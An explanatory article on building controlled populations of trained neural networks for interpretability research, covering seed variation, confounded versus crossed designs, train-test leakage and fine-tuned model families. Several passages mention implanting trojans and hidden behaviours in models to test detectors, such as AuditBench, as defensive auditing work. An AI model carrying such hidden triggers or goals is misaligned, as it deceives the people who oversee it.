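# Building Controlled Populations of Trained Models for Interpretability Research

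## What a model population is and why researchers build one

A model population is a set of trained neural networks that researchers build or collect to study together. Some papers call it a model zoo. Populations are most useful in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers usually develop interpretability tools on one network or a handful. A good result may then be due to the tool or to some peculiarity of the network, and researchers can't tell which from a single network. In a controlled population, they vary some training choices, hold the others fixed and record both, so that they can test a tool on many networks whose properties they already know.

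### One procedure, many networks

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its input is a set of numbers, which for text represent tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, sums the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. In a language model, the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The stored numbers, called *weights*, stay the same from one input to the next, while the intermediate results, called *activations*, change with the input.

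Training starts the weights at random values. It then measures the error on a batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats these two steps many thousands of times. The randomness comes mainly from the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the *seed* fixes both.

A new seed gives a different network even when everything else stays the same. The error, as a function of the weights, has many low points, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights and the path it takes from there. Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues (2022) start from this fact in *Model Zoos*, a public dataset of about 50,000 image classifiers.

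The resulting networks hardly differ in final error, the usual measure of performance. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final error of language models with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order did. Each figure comes from five models, so the differences between the figures mean little, but either source of randomness alone evidently produces most of the spread.

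The networks are still not interchangeable. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained three language models of a billion weights each on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed. The models scored almost identically on standard tests, but a classifier given a passage from one of them identified the right model 46.1% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This edge is modest, but the classifier used only text, and a tool with access to the weights may find much stronger traces. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a language model's random starting weights give it token preferences that remain detectable throughout training.

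### Why one network is not enough

A tool tested on one network has a sample size of one. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, frames this as a statistical problem. He defines a model instance by its architecture (the layout of its layers), initial weights and training data. Researchers examine an instance but usually want to make a claim about a population of instances, and they have not agreed on what a representative sample would be.

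In his own experiment, one finding transferred between models and another did not. Attention heads carry information between tokens in a language model, and he looked for heads that focus on the token just before the current one. He used nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, an openly released family of models. Such heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in every run, but the layer in which they appeared varied from seed to seed. A researcher with one seed could have reported both the timing and the layer, but could not have known that only the timing carried over.

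An interpretability tool that works on one model can also fail on another. The logit lens, which turns a language model's intermediate activations into guesses at the next token, gave sensible guesses on GPT-2. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it failed to produce plausible predictions on two other model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

A comparison also needs more than one network per condition. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) at first ranked training methods by the score of one run each, which assumes that a second run of the same method would score the same. Repeated runs with new seeds showed that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that people usually quote. The paper compares repeating runs to measuring one object twice to learn how precise a ruler is.

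Researchers use model populations in two ways, which have different requirements. The first is as a test set, where the experimenter runs a finished tool on many models with known properties and counts how often it is right. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models with hidden behaviours for this purpose, because earlier work offered only a handful.

The other use is as training data for a tool that is itself a network, called a *meta-model*. Each member of the population is one training example, with its weights as the input and its known property as the label. This takes far more models. Atkinson (2024), in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, trained 60,000 image classifiers for one meta-model, and in a second experiment needed more than 100,000 tiny networks before a meta-model could reliably tell which of two simple text patterns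 a network had been trained on. Labels are also hard to get because nobody knows for certain what an ordinary model has learned, so builders deliberately train in a property, called an *implant*.

Researchers cannot test a tool on a model they used to fit it, or on a near copy of that model, such as a snapshot from later in the same training run.

### Separating the property from everything else

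Let P be the property that a tool should detect, and let N stand for the nuisance factors, meaning every other choice behind a model that could change the tool's score. Schürholt and colleagues write the choices that generate a population as a set {D, λ, A}: the dataset D, the training settings λ (seed included) and the architecture A. P usually enters through one of these, most often the data, and N is what remains. In symbols:

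model = Train(P, N)

score = Tool(model)

The score therefore depends on both. Suppose the dependence is as simple as possible, with P equal to 1 for models that have the implant and 0 for clean ones, and a single nuisance factor N:

score = a + bP + cN + random error

The expected gap between the scores of implanted and clean models is then

b + c × (average N among implanted models − average N among clean models)

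Only b concerns the implant. The second term is zero if the tool is insensitive to N (c = 0) or if N has the same average in both groups. The builder of a population does not know c in advance but can choose how N is distributed.

Suppose a population of 200 image classifiers includes 100 with a *trojan*, an implanted response to a trigger that leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged. For example, a trojaned classifier might label any picture with a small yellow square a dog. To make sure the trojan was learned, the builders trained these 100 networks for 20,000 steps, but they trained the clean ones for only 10,000. If weights grow during training, so that the longer-trained networks all have larger weights, a detector trained on this population can get every answer right by checking weight size, without learning anything about trojans. Testing the detector on 40 held-out networks will not reveal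 the problem, because the trojaned networks among them also trained for longer and have larger weights.

This design is *confounded* because P and N always change together. In a *crossed* design, every value of P occurs with every value of N, which here gives four groups of 50.

| Type of model | Number in confounded design | Number in crossed design | Output of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan, 20,000 steps | 100 | 50 | Trojan (right) |
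| Trojan, 10,000 steps | 0 | 50 | Clean (wrong) |
| Clean, 20,000 steps | 0 | 50 | Trojan (wrong) |
| Clean, 10,000 steps | 100 | 50 | Clean (right) |
| Detector's accuracy | 100% | 50% | |

On the crossed population, the same detector does no better than chance. Weight size alone doesn't help a new detector trained there, so the detector has to rely on something that trojaned networks share at both training lengths. Adding more models to the first design would not have fixed it. Because N always equals P in that design, the gap in scores is b + c, and measuring that sum more precisely does not separate b from c.

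Crossing factors means training models for every combination of their values, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Five factors with two values each make 32 combinations, and ten make 1,024. Builders therefore cross the few factors they suspect most, fix some others, and let the rest vary randomly, for example by using a new random seed for every model. Fixing a factor prevents it from confounding the tool's results, but those results then hold only for the fixed value, so an experiment on one architecture supports claims only about that architecture.

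Some nuisance factors are hard to vary separately from the implanted behaviour. Extra training on a narrow behaviour can damage a model in general ways, and a tool may detect that damage rather than the behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published language models with implanted decision rules and found that on average they kept only 85.7% of the original model's score on a test of chat quality. Giving the clean models the same amount of extra training on harmless data partly addresses this problem. The strength of the behaviour is another such factor, because a behaviour that shows up more often is easier to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) adjusts training until models made in different ways have similar *expression rates*, meaning that they show the behaviour on a similar share of relevant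 prompts.

### Permutation symmetry

Tools that compare weights across models face a further obstacle, which exists even between networks that behave identically. Consider a network with one input x and two neurons in its middle layer, where relu(z) means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

first neuron = relu(2x)

second neuron = relu(−x)

output = 3 × first neuron + 5 × second neuron

Its weights, in order, are (2, −1, 3, 5). Swapping the two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list to (−1, 2, 5, 3). Both networks give the same output for every input, such as 6 for x = 1 and 10 for x = −2, because the order of a sum does not matter. But the two lists differ in every entry, and their average, (0.5, 0.5, 4, 4), is a different network that gives 4 instead of 6 for x = 1.

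This is *permutation symmetry*. A layer of n neurons has n! equivalent orderings, more than 3.6 million for ten neurons, and training from different seeds generally produces different ones. Attention heads within a layer can also be reordered, which is why Trott calls their position arbitrary. A meta-model that takes raw weights as input must learn that all these orderings represent the same function. Some researchers build meta-models whose structure accounts for the symmetry. Atkinson instead added reordered copies of each network to the training data. His meta-model predicted which of 1,000 image classes a network could recognise, and the right class was among its top ten answers 47% of the time without the copies and 86.2% with them. The problem is milder for models that start from one shared trained network, since they begin with the same ordering and small updates largely preserve it.

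### Tools that recur in the literature

A *white-box* tool works on a model's weights or activations, while a *black-box* tool uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Five white-box tools appear repeatedly in work on language models.

A model's last step multiplies its final activations by a fixed matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. The *logit lens* applies the same matrix to the activations of an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It works only to the extent that earlier layers represent things in the same way as the last one.

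A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers label these entries, called features, by looking at the texts that activate them. The autoencoder's own seed is an added nuisance factor because it affects which features the dictionary contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that often fewer than half of the features stay the same when that seed changes.

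*Activation steering* adds a vector to a model's activations while it generates text, and the experimenter observes what changes. Szablewski and colleagues take the average difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original model, then steer with that difference on unrelated prompts. Another language model guesses the implanted behaviour from the resulting text. Studying a model by comparing it with a reference model is called *model diffing*.

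An *activation oracle* is a language model that accepts another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them in plain language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples of questions with known answers, such as what instructions the model had received or which words came just before. All those activations came from the original model, but the researchers then applied the oracle to fine-tuned versions without training it further. This assumes that fine-tuning mostly preserves how activations represent information. The oracles' scores need careful interpretation because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes, an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone.

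*Gradient attribution* measures influence on a model's output. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer yes or no based on a list of ten facts. For each fact, they computed how fast the difference between the "yes" and "no" scores would change if the numbers that encode that fact changed slightly. A large value suggests that the decision depends on that fact.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

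Most populations of language models consist of copies of an already trained network, the *base model*, that researchers have fine-tuned (trained further on new data). *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model on target responses, raising the probability of each token in them. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses to the same prompt, and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

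Either objective can change all the weights, which is *full fine-tuning*, or only a small addition to them. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, is the usual method of the second kind. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank, r, is the width of the thin matrices, and α is a scaling constant. B starts at zero, so training begins at the base model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 65,536. This reduction helps anyone who needs many models. Hu and colleagues calculate that storing 100 adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 35 terabytes as full copies, but 354 gigabytes as one base model with 100 LoRA adapters.

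LoRA and full fine-tuning often perform equally well, but they change a model's weights differently. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets and falls behind once the data exceed what the adapter can store. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) broke weight matrices down into directions ranked by importance. After LoRA training, some of the top-ranked directions resembled none in the base model. This almost never happened after full fine-tuning, even when the two models were equally accurate on their task. A population with LoRA-trained implants and fully fine-tuned clean models would therefore repeat the mistake with training length, since a detector could succeed by looking for these new directions.

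## Populations trained from scratch with varied seeds and settings

The most direct way to build a population is to train every network from random starting weights, changing the seed, the training settings or both between runs. The builder then knows everything that went into each network. The networks are usually small, because training from scratch takes a lot of compute. What the builder knows is mostly training details, such as the optimiser, learning rate and final accuracy, which few people want a tool to detect. But these populations have let researchers measure how strongly nuisance factors show up in a network's weights and how easily a tool's test score can come out too high.

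### Reading accuracy and settings from weights

In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 image classifiers, roughly 30,000 on each of four sets of small greyscale pictures. All had the same architecture, with 4,970 weights. The researchers chose each network's other settings at random, including the optimiser (the rule for updating weights), the learning rate (the size of the updates) and the initialisation method (the formula for drawing the starting weights). They tried to predict each network's accuracy on new pictures from its weights alone.

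The predictors took either the raw weights or a 56-number summary of them. The summary contains the mean, variance and five percentiles for each of the four layers, calculated separately for ordinary weights and for biases (constants that neurons add to their sums). On CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures of animals and vehicles, a predictor made of decision trees reached an R² of 0.984 with the summary and 0.970 with the raw weights. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

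These scores are less impressive than they look. Many of the networks learned nothing and scored about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes, so part of the task was to separate failed networks from working ones. For two of the optimisers, a single threshold could do this, because the largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in every failed network and above 0.1 in all the others. A predictor given only the seven training settings, and no weights, reached 0.934.

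The predictors carried over to new networks to some extent. Predictors fitted to networks trained on one set of pictures ranked networks trained on another with a Kendall correlation of 0.60 to 0.80, meaning they put 80% to 90% of pairs in the right order. On 216 much larger networks, the correlation between the predictions and accuracy on new pictures was between 0.28 and 0.59.

Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) predicted networks' training settings from their weights in *Classifying the classifier*. They trained 16,000 image classifiers on five datasets and saved each one 20 times during training. A meta-model given all of a network's weights could identify most settings fairly accurately, though not the batch size (the number of examples per update). A meta-model given only 5,000 consecutive weights, about 5% of a typical network, still did much better than guessing on most settings.

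The initialisation method left the clearest local trace, followed by the activation function (the non-linear function inside each layer) and the optimiser. The training data were generally harder to identify, even though the five datasets were as different as handwritten digits and photographs. This suggests that implants will be hard to find, because builders usually introduce them through the data and change far less of it than switching datasets would. If the settings also vary across the population, the tool has to find a weak signal among stronger ones.

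A small change in the training data can still be visible in the weights when little else varies. Clemens (2021), in *MLDS*, presented thousands of networks trained on volunteers' computers under controlled conditions. Networks trained on identical data clustered in weight space, and a small change to the data moved them measurably apart. According to the volunteer project, MLC@Home, the first dataset has 10,000 networks for each of five simple machines, which turn a series of commands into a series of outputs. Each network has 4,364 weights. The second dataset uses the same machines, except that one sequence of three commands inverts the next three outputs.

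This is in effect a trojan, so the pair of datasets is an early controlled population with an implant. The machines in the first dataset range from trivial to very hard to learn, and the added trigger may well make them harder. Networks with the trigger could therefore differ from the others simply because they learned their task less well, so anyone training a detector on this population would still need to check for differences in training.

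### The three configurations of *Model Zoos*

Other groups built populations for their own projects, which made results from different papers hard to compare. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) mentions, for example, a 2021 zoo of 3,900 two-layer networks that distinguish Tetris shapes. Schürholt and colleagues built *Model Zoos* as a common resource, with 50,360 networks in 27 zoos, trained on eight image datasets.

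Within each zoo, the dataset and architecture stay fixed. Most zoos use a grid of settings that crosses initialisation method, activation function, optimiser, learning rate, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) and weight decay (steadily shrinking the weights). For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the grid has 4 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 256 combinations. The three configurations differ in how they combine settings with seeds:

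| Configuration | Settings | Seeds | Networks for MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | Full grid | Ten newly drawn seeds for each combination | 2,560 |
| Fixed seeds | Full grid | Seeds 1 to 10 for every combination | 2,560 |
| Seeds only | One combination | Seeds 1 to 1,000 | 1,000 |

Eight pairings of a dataset with a small architecture, each in all three configurations, make up 24 of the zoos. The other three vary only the seed and use ResNet-18, a widely used image classifier with about 11 million weights.

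The seeds-only zoos show the effect of changing the seed alone. In the zoo of the smallest networks trained on STL-10, a harder set of photographs, accuracy averaged 39.0% with a standard deviation of 1.0 points, but two networks gave the same answer to an average of 48.4% of the pictures. Their weight vectors were almost perpendicular. The ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 agreed on 93.4% of pictures, but much of that agreement follows from their accuracy of 92.1%, since two networks that accurate must agree on at least 84.2%.

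The grids make performance vary more. On MNIST, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.9 points in the seeds-only zoo and about 30 points in the other two.

### Seed leakage

Schürholt and colleagues also tested how well linear models predict a network's properties, using either its raw weights or summary statistics for each layer. Their results for MNIST show how the choice of seeds can inflate a score:

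| Property predicted | Raw weights, fixed seeds | Raw weights, random seeds | Layer statistics, fixed seeds | Layer statistics, random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initialisation method (share correct) | 94.3% | 42.6% | 79.8% | 77.6% |
| Activation function (share correct) | 81.2% | 45.5% | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| Accuracy (R²) | 0.67 | −0.11 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Guessing which of the four initialisation methods was used would be right about 25% of the time. A linear model on raw weights seems to identify the method almost every time when seeds are fixed, but it does only modestly better than guessing when they are random.

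The difference comes from the starting weights. Two runs with the same seed and initialisation method start from the same point, so the fixed-seed grid has only 4 × 10 = 40 starting points, each shared by 64 networks. If 70% of the networks go into the training set at random, about 45 of those 64 end up there, and most of the others are in the validation and test sets. Training moves the weights, but evidently not far enough to remove the traces of where they started. The linear model can learn which method goes with each of the 40 starting points, then use this to classify test networks that share them. With random seeds, nearly every test network has a starting point that does not appear in the training set.

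Layer statistics avoid this problem because they do not depend on the position of each weight. They describe the distribution of the weights, which the initialisation method determines. For example, drawing weights from a bell curve produces a few extreme values, while drawing them evenly from a fixed range produces none. This holds for any seed, so the statistics work almost as well on new seeds as on old ones.

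Seed leakage can occur even when the factors are fully crossed. In the fixed-seed grid, crossing keeps the seed from being confounded with the initialisation method, but the test networks are still not independent of the training networks. A population therefore needs a sound train-test split as well as a sound design. A tool that takes raw weights as input should be tested on seeds that do not occur in the training set.

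Fixing the seed lets a researcher compare two learning rates from the same starting point, which removes one source of noise. The dataset therefore includes both fixed-seed and varied-seed grids.

### Repeated settings and repeated checkpoints

Researchers have disagreed about whether to train the same combination of settings with several seeds. Unterthiner and colleagues used only one seed per combination, arguing that repeats would put very similar networks in both the training set and the test set. They suspected that this had happened in a 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, which predicted the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data. That study used three seeds per combination and did not keep the repeats together.

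The size of the possible error follows from two figures. In the data from the 2019 study, the variance of the gap was about 10⁻⁵ among networks that differed only in seed and about 10⁻³ among all networks. Suppose that a predictor recognises the settings of a test network and simply repeats the gap of a training network with the same settings. The difference between two such networks has a variance of 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the predictor's R² would be about

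1 − (2 × 10⁻⁵) / 10⁻³ = 0.98

It would reach this score without having learned anything about why some networks generalise better than others.

With only one seed per combination of settings, researchers can't separate the effect of the settings from chance. Schürholt and colleagues repeated each combination ten times to make this possible. Putting all repeats of a combination in the same part of the split largely resolves the objection to repeats, which is more about careless splitting than about the repeats themselves.

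A grid that reuses the same seeds for every combination of settings needs a stricter split, because test networks can resemble training networks through either their settings or their seed. One solution is to train the tool on networks with seeds 1 to 7 and 70% of the combinations, and to test it on networks with seeds 8 to 10 and the remaining combinations. This uses 49% of the networks for training and 9% for testing, and leaves 42% unused. Drawing a new seed for every run leaves fewer networks unused, because only the settings can then repeat.

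Checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training, raise the same issue more acutely. Most runs in *Model Zoos* have 51 checkpoints, one from before training and one after each of 50 passes through the data. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical. If a researcher randomly assigned 70% of checkpoints to the training set, a test checkpoint from the middle of a run would have a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of having at least one direct neighbour there. Schürholt and colleagues therefore keep all checkpoints of a run in one part of the split. As they describe it, the split does not group runs by settings, so the training set may still contain runs with the same settings as a test network.

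The rule also affects how to count the sample size. *Model Zoos* has more than 3.8 million saved network states, including those of pruned copies in which many weights are zero, but for most purposes the sample size is 50,360, the number of separate runs. A pruned copy belongs in the same part of the split as its original.

### A zoo built to cover different phases

A population can span a wide range of accuracies without including different kinds of network. In *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025) proposed a more direct test of variety. They borrowed the idea of *phases* from statistical physics, where a substance changes gradually within a phase, such as liquid water, and abruptly between phases. Earlier work had found similar regions in neural network training.

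Their zoos vary two quantities. *Load* is the amount or difficulty of the data relative to the size of the network, which they change mainly by making networks wider or narrower. *Temperature* is the noisiness of training, which they raise with smaller batches or a higher learning rate. They trained each combination with three seeds, producing about 2,500 networks in 12 zoos. Ten zoos contain image networks, one contains 264 small GPT-2 language models, and one contains 420 networks that solve a physics equation. The networks have between 11,000 and 900 million weights.

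To check whether the zoos cover all the known phases, the researchers measured four things:

- **Training loss** is the error on the training data.
- **Sharpness** is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move away from their final values.
- **Mode connectivity** compares two networks by looking for a path of low loss between their weights. It equals the average loss of the two networks minus the loss at the point on the path that differs most from this average. If the two losses are 0.1 and 0.3 and the path rises to 0.9, connectivity is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7. A negative value means that a barrier separates the networks.
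- **Similarity** is how closely the outputs of networks with different seeds correspond, by a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA).

Each phase has its own pattern:

| Phase | Training loss | Sharpness | Connectivity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: underfitted and undersized | High | High | Negative | – |
| II: underfitted | High | High | Positive | – |
| III: undersized | Low | Low | Negative | – |
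| IV-A: generalising | Low | Low | Near zero | High |
| IV-B: overfitted | Low | Low | Near zero | Low |

The researchers mapped these measurements over every grid and report that all the phases occur in their zoos, although the boundaries differ between architectures and tasks. This is a stronger check than a histogram of accuracies, but the best physics networks had high sharpness where the scheme predicts low, and connectivity was a noisy measure for the language models. The paper also contradicts itself about the last two phases. It defines IV-A as the generalising phase and IV-B as the overfitted one, but its results associate IV-B with the best accuracy on new data.

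A method can work in one phase and fail in another. Networks from phase IV often kept more of their accuracy after heavy pruning, while some underfitted networks lost it quickly. Averaging a network's weights over several points in training helped most at high temperature and did little in phase IV. A researcher who tested either method on only one network could easily mistake the effect of the phase for the quality of the method, and the same could happen with an interpretability tool.

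### Language models with several seeds

Most language models are trained only once, because a second run costs as much as the first. Pythia, the open family from the previous section, originally had one run for each of its ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine new seeds for each of the five smallest sizes, up to 410 million weights. Including the original runs, there are ten seeds per size and 50 runs. Each run has 154 checkpoints and was trained on the same collection of English text, about 300 billion tokens.

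The new seeds change both the starting weights and the training sequences. The software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a different seed changes the contents of the sequences as well as their order. For the 160-million-weight model, the release also includes three runs that vary only the data and three that vary only the starting weights, so researchers can study the two effects separately.

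Earlier suites covered less. MultiBERTs has 25 seeds of BERT, an older type of language model that fills in missing words, but all are the same size and only five have intermediate checkpoints. Another suite has ten runs of GPT-2 at two sizes. A third group trained a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model from ten seeds but did not publish the checkpoints.

The runs in PolyPythias reached similar scores but often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If each question has four options and the models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs gave the same answer 25% + 0.5 × 75% = 62.5% of the time. Kappa was higher, about 0.7, after only 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The researchers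 suspect that the models all began with the same wrong default answers, so high agreement doesn't necessarily mean that models have learned the same thing.

In two of the ten runs at the largest size, the loss jumped during training and the final accuracy was unusually low. Statistics of these models' weights, such as average size and variance, departed from the normal pattern long before their scores fell. A researcher who had picked one run of this size at random would have had a one in five chance of studying an abnormal model, and without the other runs for comparison would have had no easy way to know.

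### Whether mechanisms recur across seeds

Interpretability researchers often describe a *circuit*, a small set of components that together perform a task inside a model. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models develop during training, points out that when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small, researchers usually don't know whether the same circuit exists in a model trained with another seed.

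The largest test so far concerns attention heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 1,210 language models in 26 configurations that differed in depth, number of heads, optimiser and other features. They trained 50 seeds for each of 24 configurations and five for each of two versions of GPT-2 Small.

Their measure uses a head's attention pattern, a table of how much each token in a prompt draws on each earlier token. They compared a head in one model with every head in the same layer of another model by taking the cosine similarity of the two patterns and averaging it over 100 prompts. They kept the highest score from each of the other models and averaged these scores. The arbitrary order of heads within a layer does not affect the result because the method searches the whole layer for the best match.

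In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Other deep models had a similar dip in the middle layers. The dip remained when the researchers allowed matches from any layer, so heads moving to a neighbouring layer do not fully explain it.

Unrelated heads also get fairly high scores, especially on short prompts, because the first token can attend only to itself. A score of 0.70 therefore does not mean that 70% of heads recur. In a two-token prompt, for example, one head's second token might put 0.9 of its attention on the first token and 0.1 on itself, while another head's does the opposite. Their patterns, (1, 0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0.1, 0.9), have a cosine similarity of 1.18 / 1.82 = 0.65, even though the heads have opposite patterns at the only token where attention can vary. Picking the best of eight candidates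 raises the score further. The measure is therefore better for comparing layers than for deciding how many heads are the same. Bali and colleagues also found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, which may be partly due to this arithmetic.

In later layers, switching off a single head tended to affect the model's predictions more if the head was less stable, although the correlations were small and noisy. Some of the most important heads in one model may therefore be hard to find in another.

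Training choices also affect how far mechanisms recur. The researchers trained matching sets of models with Adam, a standard optimiser, and AdamW, a version that also shrinks the weights a little at every step. AdamW made attention heads clearly more stable in the deeper models, while the models' ability to predict text hardly changed. A finding about recurrence under one optimiser may therefore not hold under another, even when the models predict text about equally well.

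The *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads. This would help explain how models with different heads reach similar predictions. But the researchers measured the stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, and the two scales are not directly comparable.

The timing of the previous-token heads that Trott studied was more consistent across runs than their location. A curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the heads' strength across all sizes and seeds, though larger models developed the heads slightly earlier. In the smallest model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Trott also reports an average correlation of 0.99 between the development curves of two seeds of the same size, but any two curves that rise once and then level off will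 correlate strongly. The narrow window in which the heads appeared, between about 500 and 2,000 steps, is better evidence of consistent timing.

The result for position was similar for a more complex function. Rivière and Trott's *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied heads that help a model work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies, following nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model through all 154 checkpoints. According to *Position*, the heads that mattered most for this task were in different layers in different seeds.

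Comparing whole circuits across models requires a baseline from a single model, because the circuits found also depend on the prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied the prompts for four tasks in three models, for example by changing the sentence structure, and searched for a separate circuit for each variant. It then compared the most important 5% of connections for 136 pairs of variants. The median overlap, the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits, was between 0.45 and 0.55, depending on how well the circuits worked on each other's prompts. Two circuits with 100 connections each would therefore share roughly 62 to 71. If circuits from two seeds overlap this much but were found with different prompts, the seed may have had no effect.

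There is less evidence about the features of sparse autoencoders. Autoencoders trained on the same language model with different seeds are known to learn different features. A study that compared features between language models with different seeds would have to separate this effect from any real difference between the models.

### Five ways in which a finding can generalise

These results can be compatible if "the same mechanism" has more than one meaning. Trott proposes five axes along which a finding can carry over from one model to another. He takes the idea from neurophysiology, where researchers compare cells in different animals by function, connections and other properties.

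| Axis | What carries over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Some component does the job | Induction heads occur in models of many sizes |
| Developmental | It appears at the same stage of training | Previous-token heads appear after about 1,000 steps |
| Positional | It is in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Previous-token heads do so only loosely |
| Relational | It interacts with other components in the same way | Induction heads work together with previous-token heads |
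| Configurational | It has the same geometry in weight or activation space | Heads at similar relative depths have similar activation patterns |

An *induction head* finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later "Harry", the head favours "Potter". Trott considers induction heads a strong candidate for a general mechanism because they do well on the first four axes. The example in the last row comes from Bali and colleagues, who compared heads across their architectures.

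The axes make claims easier to test. "GPT-2 has a circuit for this task" could mean that every similar model has some circuit that can do the task, or that the circuit always occupies the same layers. The second claim can be false even if the first is true. Trott thinks two circuits must at least match on the functional axis to count as the same. He acknowledges that his experiment does not establish a functional match for previous-token heads, because he measured where the heads attend and not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

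One objection is that automated tools may soon analyse each new model from scratch, so findings will not need to generalise. Trott replies that researchers would still want to explain why the results for two models agree or differ. Another reply is that someone must first know whether the tool works, which is a claim about many models. Even an auditor who cares about only one model would base their trust in the tool on its record with others.

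A second, practical objection is that few developers release several seeds or any checkpoints. Trott accepts this and adds that the existing models are not a representative sample, since developers chose them for research or commercial reasons. He suggests starting with Pythia and OLMo 2, another openly released family. Of the two, Pythia has the ten-seed suite that a study of seeds requires.

### What the labels leave out

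Most populations trained from scratch vary the nuisance factors, N, but have no safety-relevant property, P. Their labels record settings, accuracy and the stage of training, not whether a network is deceptive or has a hidden goal. Researchers can use these populations to measure how much a tool's score changes when nothing relevant has changed, but not to test whether the tool responds to P.

They are still useful for measuring false alarms. If a trojan detector raises no alarms on the 1,000 clean networks of a seeds-only zoo, its true false-alarm rate on such networks is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If it raises none on ten clean seeds of a Pythia model, the upper bound is only about 26%. Neither test measures how many trojans the detector would catch, since a detector that never raises an alarm on any network would pass both.

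Behaviour that varies by chance between seeds is a poor substitute for implanted behaviour. Van der Wal and colleagues found large differences in gender bias scores between their training runs, but they attribute these mainly to unreliable tests. A tool trained with those scores as labels would therefore learn mostly to predict measurement noise.

The trigger networks from MLC@Home have a known implant, but they are tiny and imitate simple machines. The ten-seed Pythia models are much larger, but they only continue text, and their developers did not train them to follow instructions or act as assistants. Many behaviours that concern safety researchers, such as hiding a goal from a user, require abilities that these models lack. To study such behaviours in many models, builders generally start from a capable model that someone else has trained.

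## Models that share a backbone: fine-tuning, frozen layers and partial retraining

When researchers start from an existing model, every new member of the population inherits most of what that model has learned. This saves compute, but it also makes the members similar in ways unrelated to the property under study. The layers that several models share are called their *backbone*, and researchers can freeze these layers or train them further.

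*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes such families as *model trees*. The root is a pretrained model, and every other model was fine-tuned from the weights of exactly one parent. Models with the same parent are siblings. A population trained from scratch is a forest in which each tree has one model.

### Four ways to make relatives

| Method | What stays identical | What varies | Question it isolates |
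|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all weights | Only the starting weights | Potentially every weight | What new data or settings do to a given network |
| Train an adapter on frozen weights | All the base model's weights | The adapter | What a small, removable update can add |
| Freeze early layers and train a new output head | The early layers and their activations on any given input | The head, meaning the final layers that produce the answer | What later layers can do with a fixed representation |
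| Reset some layers and retrain from new seeds | The kept layers, at least at the start | The new random weights and whatever they become | Which parts of the solution follow from the kept layers, and which depend on chance |

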